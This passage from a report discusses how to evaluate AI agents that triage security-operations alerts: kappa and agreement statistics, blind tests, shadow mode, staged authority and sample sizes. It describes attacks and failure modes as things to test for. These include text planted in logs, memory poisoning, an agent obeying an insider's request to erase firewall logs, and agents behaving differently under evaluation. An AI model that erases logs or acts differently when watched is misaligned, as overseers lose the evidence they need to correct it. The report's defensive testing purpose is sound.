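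The analysts also see the agent's verdict before they choose a closing reason. When the agent's accuracy was around 60%, they told Elastic that they had stopped reading its summaries, so their decisions were probably fairly independent of the agent. Now they read the summaries and can close a case with one click on a button labelled "AI Correct". Elastic added the button after the other improvements, so it may not have contributed to the original rise in accuracy, but it will make later agreement rates harder to interpret.

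The added context may well have made the agents much better. Elastic could check this by asking other analysts to judge a random sample of closed cases again, without seeing the agents' verdicts or the original closing reasons.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Analysts don't always want a verdict from a model. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered and could use the model however they liked, as long as they didn't enter confidential data.

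Analysts most often asked about computer commands (31% of queries), typically what a command did. Another 22% of queries were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Most conversations were short, and analysts seldom asked the model to decide a case. Use was very uneven among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, and 34 were in the low-use group.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model as an aid and made the decisions themselves. The set-up made this likely, because GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems and couldn't look up evidence. Analysts might use a security agent quite differently, because it can do both. Singh and colleagues also didn't score GPT-4's answers, so the study can't show whether the explanations were right or improved analysts' decisions.

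The study covers only one company, which is typical of this research. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) lists seven studies of practitioners, including its own 25 interviews. Three of them deal with generative AI, and only the interviews cover more than one organisation.

### Analysts as an imperfect standard

In *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), 51 participants were given a written guide and decided whether to escalate each of 50 "impossible travel" alerts. These alerts are raised when someone logs in from two distant cities in less time than it would take to travel between them. On average, about 75% of participants judged an alert correctly, but the share ranged from 16% to 100% across alerts. Based on the published averages and spread, two participants chosen at random would have agreed on an alert only about 71% of the time.

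Some of this disagreement may come from the answer key. On at least one alert, the participants who did worst overall were right more often than those who did best, which suggests that the alert was misleading or that its label was doubtful. The participants weren't necessarily working analysts, and they spent a median of under 20 seconds per alert, so professionals with more time and evidence might agree more.

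Half the participants received a set of alerts in which 50% were false alarms, and the rest received a set in which 86% were false alarms. Average accuracy per alert was almost the same in both groups. This is mild evidence against the idea that many false alarms quickly make people careless, though a session of about 15 minutes can't show the effect of months of false alarms.

Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in an analyst's decision accuracy as Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(0) is accuracy at the start of a shift and Q(t) is accuracy t hours later. The evidence they cite for this decline in SOCs is mainly analysts' own impressions. They also describe how overloaded analysts cope, for example by suppressing whole classes of alerts or relying on the tool's severity score. An agent that learns from those analysts' decisions may learn the same shortcuts.

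Scoring an agent against analysts' past decisions can also make a good agent look bad. Suppose a SOC's past alerts include 50 attacks, and its analysts dismissed 10 of them without anyone noticing. An agent that catches all 50 would appear to have raised 10 false alarms, while one that copied all the analysts' decisions, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score.

### 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.37

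Because nearly all alerts are harmless, two judges can agree on most of them while disagreeing about which ones matter. Suppose an analyst and an agent review the same 1,000 alerts, and each escalates 50:

| | Analyst escalates | Analyst dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Agent dismisses | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 alerts, or 94%. But if each had picked 50 alerts at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% on average: 0.25% that both escalated (0.05 × 0.05) and 90.25% that both dismissed (0.95 × 0.95). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

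kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the analyst and the agent achieved 37% of the possible improvement over chance. An agent that dismissed every alert would agree with the analyst more often, 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

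Kappa also depends on how common attacks are in the test. The engineers who labelled SIR-Bench agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, and about 60% of those cases were attacks. If both engineers labelled that share as attacks, they would agree by chance about 52% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.88. A SOC should therefore compare the agent's kappa with the kappa between two of its own analysts on the same alerts. If the analysts reach only 0.40 with each other, a kappa of 0.37 is close to human agreement.

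Neither number shows who is right. To find out, suppose experts review every alert that at least one of the two escalated:

| Alerts | Number | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both escalated | 20 | 15 |
| Only the agent escalated | 30 | 12 |
| Only the analyst escalated | 30 | 6 |
| Both dismissed | 920 | Not yet known |

Of the 33 known attacks, the agent missed 6 and the analyst missed 12. This difference may be due to chance, since a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time if the two were equally good. They missed different attacks, which may be the more useful finding. If the SOC investigated every alert that either of them escalated, it would review 80 alerts instead of 50 and catch all 33 attacks.

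The agent and the analyst both dismissed 920 alerts, and any attacks among them would raise both miss rates. If experts check 100 of these alerts at random and find no attacks, the 920 could still include up to about 26. If there were 26, the agent would have missed 54% of all attacks instead of 18%, and the analyst 64% instead of 36%.

### A blind comparison

A fair comparison gives the agent and the analysts the same task and hides the source of each verdict from whoever judges it.

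1. **Choose the cases in advance.** Use a random sample of the SOC's alerts to measure the workload, and staged attacks to measure misses. Report the two sets separately, because mixing them changes the share of attacks.
2. **Freeze the evidence.** Give the agent and the analysts the same copy of the logs, the same search tools and the same local documents. Otherwise, whoever looks later may see records that the other could not.
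3. **Set one time limit.** If the SOC normally allows ten minutes per alert, allow both sides ten minutes and record how much they use. An unlimited agent against a hurried analyst would be a test of the deadline.
4. **Use several analysts per case.** At least three people should judge each case independently, without seeing the agent's verdict, and nobody should judge the same case twice. Their disagreements show how much variation is normal.
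5. **Hide who wrote what.** Put every verdict and its evidence into the same short form, and remove names, times and telltale phrasing. Elastic already makes its outputs anonymous when it compares models. Experts can then guess whether a person or the agent wrote each verdict, and if they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.
6. **Have experts judge the disagreements.** Two experts should decide each case separately, using any later evidence, before they discuss it. They should also review some cases on which everyone agreed, since a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

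The results should list missed attacks, false alarms and abstentions separately, along with how serious each missed attack was.

Some disagreements come from different thresholds for escalating. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026), a simulation without human participants, treats a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm. With that weighting, it makes sense to escalate any alert with at least a 9.1% chance of being an attack (1 ÷ (1 + 10)). An analyst who follows this rule and an agent that escalates only above 50% would disagree about an alert that both consider 20% likely to be an attack. Asking both for a probability as well as a verdict would show that only their thresholds differ, and the SOC could then adjust the agent's threshold instead of replacing the agent.

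The SOC also needs a group of analysts who see the agent's verdicts, to test how the agent affects their decisions. Some of those verdicts should be deliberately wrong, including both missed attacks and false alarms. These analysts can record a first judgement before they see the agent's verdict. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) counts how often analysts change their first judgement after reading an AI's explanation. The tester should split those changes into corrections and new mistakes. Recording a first judgement may make analysts more careful than they would be in daily work, so another group should see the agent's verdict straight away.

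### Shadow mode

Shadow mode allows a similar comparison on live alerts, as long as the agent's verdicts go to a separate store that the analysts can't see. This rules out an arrangement like Elastic's. The agent's searches also need time stamps, so that reviewers can tell whether an analyst had access to evidence that arrived after the agent's search.

Experts can't review every disagreement, because a 6% disagreement rate on 20,000 alerts a day produces 1,200 of them. Each week, a SOC could review a random sample of 50 alerts that only the agent escalated, 50 that only the analyst escalated, and 100 that both dismissed. It would then have to weight the results by the size of each group. If only the analyst escalated 4,200 alerts that week, and 5 of the 50 sampled from that group turn out to be attacks, the agent dismissed an estimated 420 attack alerts that the analysts caught, with a plausible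 range of about 180 to 900.

Shadow mode also lets the SOC measure fatigue directly by inserting similar staged attacks at the beginning and end of shifts and comparing the analysts' miss rates. The agent should receive the same attacks at the same times, because if its miss rate changes in the same way, the cause is probably the alerts or the data rather than fatigue.

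## What should a system have to show before it may close alerts or act?

A SOC can base an agent's authority on test results by expanding that authority in small steps and deciding in advance which results would justify or reverse each step. National cybersecurity agencies recommend a similar approach, most fully in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA and NSA in the United States and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy in phases, evaluate the agent continuously, and use the results to decide when to expand or reduce its authority.

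### Five stages of authority

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further | Result that stops or reverses progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Judge recorded alerts | Miss rate and investigation load within set limits, and better results than a simple rule | The score depends on a few rule names or on repeats of one incident |
| Attack tests | Investigate in an isolated copy of the network | Results within a separate limit for each kind of stress | The agent breaks any one limit, whatever its average |
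| Shadow mode | Judge live alerts, with its verdicts hidden from analysts | It catches at least as many attacks as the analysts do, staged ones included | It does clearly worse than in replay, so the replay was unrealistic |
| Closing selected alert types | Close alerts of approved types and pass on the rest | Staged attacks and random rechecks stay within the limit | Experts find a real attack among the closed alerts, or the agent closes too many staged ones |
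| Limited reversible actions | Take listed actions on listed machines and accounts | Each new action needs its own trial | The agent picks a wrong target, or an action proves hard to undo |

Permission to close alerts should be granted one alert type at a time. Mitiga, a security vendor, similarly recommends granting trust separately for each part of the agent's job, such as enrichment, recommendation and action. Good types to start with are common alerts that can be resolved by checking a record the attacker can't reach, such as an alert about a scan that matches the company's own scanning schedule. It also helps if an attack the system missed would probably set off another alert.

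Reversible actions are safer, but they can still do harm. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Analysts can reopen a closed alert, but only if something prompts them to look at it again. A SOC that lets an agent close alerts therefore needs a rule that reopens them when the same user or machine appears in a later escalation. Isolating a laptop is easy to undo, but the user can't recover the lost hours of work. An automatic time limit on the isolation would limit that loss, but it would also reconnect a laptop that an attacker controls if no analyst had confirmed the isolation by then.

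The SOC also needs a numerical rule for withdrawing an agent's authority. Suppose the limit is a 1% miss rate and the SOC hides 60 independent staged attacks among its alerts each quarter. An agent exactly at the limit would miss two or more of them in about 12% of quarters, and three or more in about 2%. Two misses may be bad luck, so the SOC should run more test cases before deciding. Three are strong evidence that the agent is over the limit. If experts find a real attack among the closed alerts, the SOC should suspend closures of that type until it knows the cause. The staged attacks should look like ordinary traffic because agents may behave differently during evaluation, as ASD's ACSC and its partners warn.

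Official advice on how far along these stages organisations should be differs from what vendors already sell. The joint guidance recommends agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out letting it close most alerts, since a wrong dismissal can hide an intrusion. A separate cyber defence guide from ASD's ACSC is more permissive. It describes a SOC platform that suppresses false positives, and it suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once if people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. Neither document is legally binding. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), Blackpoint Cyber already sells an agent that autonomously contains "high-confidence" identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace.

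A buyer of such a product should test the agent's confidence scores as well as its actions. If the agent acts only when it is at least 95% confident, the buyer can count how many of those actions were right. In ALERT-BENCH, AIDA's Strategist assigned a confidence of 0.95 to an escalation that the Judge then correctly overturned.

### How many cases a limit needs

If an agent misses a share p of attacks, its chance of catching all of n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% miss rate would catch all of 300 attacks only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). No misses in 300 independent cases therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For a test of n attacks with no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3 ÷ n.

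Each miss raises the number of cases needed:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

These are the smallest tests that could justify the claim, and a good agent will often fail them. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300 attacks. A SOC that wants a fair chance of approving such an agent needs a much larger test that allows some misses. With 3,000 attacks, for example, it could allow up to 20 misses and still rule out a 1% miss rate, and the same agent would pass about 92% of the time.

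Repeated attempts create the opposite problem by giving an agent more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions of an agent, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and the SOC tests each on 300 new cases. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. Reusing the same 300 cases would be worse, because the vendor could fix the agent's errors on those cases without improving it on others. The SOC should therefore set the pass mark and the number of attempts before testing starts.

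The right limit on the miss rate depends on how many attacks the SOC receives and how well it catches them now. With 60 attack alerts a month, a 5% miss rate would mean three wrong dismissals a month, and a 1% miss rate about one every seven weeks. A SOC whose analysts already miss a tenth of attack alerts might accept 5% as an improvement. For alerts about its most important servers, it might demand much less than 1%, but few organisations could stage the thousands of attacks needed to prove a rate that low. Keeping a person in charge of those alerts makes more sense than relying on too small a test.

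AIDA missed 7 of 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, and even a test of this fairly large size leaves its true miss rate uncertain. The Wilson interval, which Tsegai and colleagues use for their error margins, gives a 95% range of about 1.5% to 6.3%, so the agent could be missing anywhere from one attack alert in 66 to one in 16. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the alerts were independent and all 225 came from one intrusion.

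### Why 300 alerts may not be 300 cases

An agent tends to catch or miss alerts from the same intrusion together. A standard correction estimates how many independent cases such alerts are worth:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Here n is the number of alerts, m is the number from each intrusion, and r is the correlation between results within an intrusion. If r is 0, the results are independent. If r is 1, the agent either catches all the alerts from an intrusion or misses them all.

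Suppose a test has 300 attack alerts, ten from each of 30 intrusions, and the agent misses none. If r is 0.5, the alerts count as about 55 independent cases, and the highest plausible miss rate is about 5%. If r is 1, they count as 30 cases, and the highest plausible miss rate is about 10%. A test with no misses gives no way to estimate r, since every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count intrusions instead of alerts.

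The correction can't fix a test with only one intrusion, such as the main ALERT-BENCH comparison. A new technique, a different target and a different set of logs add more evidence than another hundred alerts about the same web scan.

### What an average can hide

AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts overall because most of them were for web scanning, where it missed 1.4%. It missed four of the five other attack alerts, so its overall miss rate shouldn't be used to justify letting it close alerts about administrator rights.

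Results varied even within web scanning. Among the five standard designs, the best caught 68% of the alerts about probing for hidden pages, but none caught more than 50% of those about WordPress scanning. Of the 26 attack alerts that all five designs missed, 20 came from the WordPress scan.

Averaging over stress conditions hides failures in the same way. Suppose an agent misses 2% of attacks on clean data, 3% when tools disagree, 4% in a surge, 1% with a stale inventory and 30% when the logs contain planted text. The average is 8%, but an attacker who can write to the logs will plant text there, and the agent will miss 30% of those attacks.

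Each condition therefore needs its own limit on misses and enough cases to test it. The limits can differ, since a SOC might accept more misses during a rare inventory outage than from text that any website visitor could plant. The SOC should also limit the investigation load in each condition.

Nearly every agent can fail a test that requires it to meet several strict limits at once. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of catching all 300 attacks in one condition, but only a 17% chance of doing so in all six conditions of a test with 300 attacks in each. Larger tests that allow a few misses avoid this problem. Lowering the standard only for the condition the agent failed is not a safe fix, because an attacker would look for that condition.

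### Testing two problems at once

An agent may cope with planted text and with a surge but fail when both occur together. The experiments on planted text, forged events and deleted records did not also vary alert volume, so a SOC has to test this combination itself. The simplest design runs the same attack alerts under all four conditions. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of attacks dismissed out of 100:

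| | Clean logs | Planted cover story |
|---|---|---|
| Normal volume | 4 | 10 |
| Surge | 7 | 31 |

The surge alone adds 3 misses and the cover story alone adds 6, so 13 would be expected with both if the effects added up. The other 18 misses come from the combination. A likely cause would be that the agent normally checks the cover story against the ticketing system but uses up its search quota during the surge. Reserving some searches for that check would then fix the problem, and neither test alone would have suggested doing so.

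ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar hypothetical chain of failures. Agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. Partial failures then lead some agents to invent results, which others accept as true. While the system is weakened, one agent selects a malicious tool that spreads false information to the rest. Testing the tool alone, with plenty of capacity, might miss the problem.

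Five kinds of stress make ten possible pairs, so testing each pair with 59 independent attacks would take 590 cases. A SOC can start with pairs that an attacker could cause together, such as a flood of alerts and planted text, and pairs with a common cause. For example, an overloaded SIEM may both delay records and reject searches. The test should also include the people involved, because an analyst reviewing the agent's verdicts during a surge has less time to notice when a "safe" verdict is wrong.

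The most severe combination is an emergency in which the agent is unavailable. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to test how they would keep defending themselves if an AI tool fails, is taken over by an attacker or gives unreliable results. For a SOC, that means switching the agent off during an exercise and checking whether analysts can still handle the most serious alerts. If they can't, the SOC depends on the agent more than the agent's formal authority suggests.

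### Evidence for actions

Before an agent may change systems, the SOC also needs to count wrong targets, unnecessary actions and failed attempts to undo an action, using the same arithmetic as for misses. If the agent chooses correctly in all 59 of 59 independent trials, the SOC can rule out an error rate above 5%. An error rate of up to 5% might be acceptable for blocking an outside address for an hour, but not for disabling an executive's account.

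The joint guidance suggests requiring agreement between several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. Its examples of actions that need human approval, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, include resetting systems and deleting critical records. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence if they use the same model or read the same logs, because one planted record could mislead them all. A test should therefore include false evidence that every approving agent can see.

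The agencies also recommend denying agents write access to logs. In their example, an agent that installs security updates has broad access to files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. A security agent with such access could destroy the records that would reveal its mistakes, so the SOC should test this request and confirm that the permissions block it.

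### Which changes require a retest

A test result applies to the combination of model, instructions, tools, data and memory that was tested. Elastic greatly raised its agents' agreement with analysts without changing the model, so a different change to the agents' context could presumably lower it just as much. The model matters too, since AIDA missed far more attacks with GPT-OSS 120B than with GPT-4.1.

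| Change | Why earlier results may no longer hold | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its judgement and its resistance to planted text may both change | Repeat the replay and attack tests, then a short period in shadow mode |
| Instructions | A new sentence may make the agent dismiss or escalate more readily | Repeat the replay and the planted-text tests |
| Tools | A new tool brings new errors and perhaps new powers | Test cases that need the tool, including its failure, and check permissions |
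| Data sources | The source may be unreliable or contain text that outsiders write | Test false, missing and stale reports, and plant text in its fields |
| Memory | Earlier cases may influence later verdicts | Run a fixed set of cases regularly, with the current memory and with none |

Memory is the easiest of these to overlook because it can change without anyone releasing a new version. Elastic's agents read the outcomes of recent cases, so their context changes whenever an analyst closes one. An attacker might exploit this by repeatedly triggering a rule with harmless activity, waiting for analysts to close the alerts as false positives, and then launching a serious attack that triggers the same rule. This scenario is hypothetical, but a tester can imitate it by filling the memory with such closed cases before running the attack.

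The agent also needs regular tests even when nobody has changed it, because the network and the attackers change. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring for declining accuracy as data and threats evolve. In the joint guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that worked. That may be impossible if the agent depends on a model that another company updates or withdraws. A buyer should ask for advance notice of model changes and reduce the agent's authority to what it had in shadow mode until the retest is complete.

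### Who should run the tests

ASD's ACSC tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before using them, rather than rely only on vendor claims, demonstrations or limited trials. Test conditions should include noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity. It refers organisations to a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from NIST, the US standards institute, for protection against prompt injection and attempts to evade a model. Testers can check the taxonomy for kinds of attack that their test has left out. The advice contains no maximum miss rate or minimum number of cases, so each SOC has to set its own.

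The most concrete example of a customer's own test comes from a vendor. In D3 Security's *The Agentic SOC That Refuses to Guess*, the company describes how an unnamed customer, a large American provider of security services to other organisations, tried to make D3's agent fail in five ways:

- The customer broke the agent's login to the SIEM.
- It made the CrowdStrike endpoint software unavailable.
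- It compared the number of searches the agent ran with the number in its report.
- It looked for searches that mixed one client's data with another's.
- It investigated with identity data of reduced quality, after a change in the interface to the login service Okta.

D3 Security reports that the agent passed all five. When data was missing, it stated that it couldn't confirm its verdict and handed the case to a person. After the customer repaired the Okta connection, the agent repeated its searches and reached the right conclusion.

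The customer wrote the scenarios and pass marks and used its own systems, so this is better evidence than a demonstration. But D3 Security sells the agent and chose to publish the result, and it doesn't give the number of cases. If each scenario ran once, five passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. A matching number of searches also doesn't show that the report describes them correctly. None of the five scenarios included planted text or an alert surge, so the result is better evidence that the agent can be trusted to notice a broken connection than that it should be allowed to close alerts.

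Buyer guides cover more topics but come from companies with an interest in the sale. *The Hype-Free CISO's Guide to Testing an AI SOC Solution* offers a four-stage framework covering accuracy in context, fit with the team's way of working, reliability over time and lessons from users. Rochford and Bhajanka, both former Gartner analysts, produced it with Prophet Security, which sells an AI system for SOCs. According to SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026), the guide also calls for testing how well a system resists attackers and adapts to change.

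Prophet's page says fixed safeguards should govern containment, escalation and irreversible actions, while SC Media's summary puts humans in control of critical actions. To test fixed rules, testers need cases that try to get around them, and to test human approvers, they need cases with persuasive false evidence.

Prophet also sponsored Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), an article by one of its product managers. It reports Gartner's forecast that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028 but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements "without structured evaluation". The headline gives the 15% figure without that condition. Two pieces of the article's advice are useful whatever product a SOC buys. Buyers should ask whether a vendor's figures come from a trial or from sustained use, and should consider testing on alerts from detection rules they had switched off for lack of staff.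 In Prophet's survey, up to 40% of organisations had switched off some rules for this reason, so a test using only current alerts may leave out work the agent is supposed to make possible.

Besides the argument from the 3CX breach, Vuksan proposes four practical tests for buyers to apply before agents close alerts. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells file analysis and threat intelligence, so the company benefits if buyers decide that agents need stronger evidence about files. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to test other kinds of evidence just as thoroughly.

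*The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026), published by Cisco's threat-research group Talos on 1 December, makes the broadest proposal. It calls for continuous independent assurance of security products, through testing that adapts as attacks change and produces evidence others can reproduce. Liles acknowledges that research still has to establish which methods work and what they cost to sustain. Talos describes Liles's job as working between its product teams and the outside laboratories that test the products. Cisco sells security products, so it would have a stake in how such a scheme scored them, and the laboratories would gain customers.

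Most SOCs can't afford to stage 300 separate intrusions, but an independent laboratory could stage them once and test many products on them. It would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly so that vendors couldn't tune their agents to the test. If the laboratory depended on vendors' fees, it would have a reason not to publish bad results.

However, a laboratory can't reproduce each customer's exceptions, permissions and forgotten scripts, so the SOC would still need its own replay, a period in shadow mode and a smaller set of staged attacks. The SOC should also check that the laboratory tested the same model, instructions and tools that the SOC will use. If the vendor has changed the model since the test, even a flawless score on 300 intrusions may not apply to the new version.
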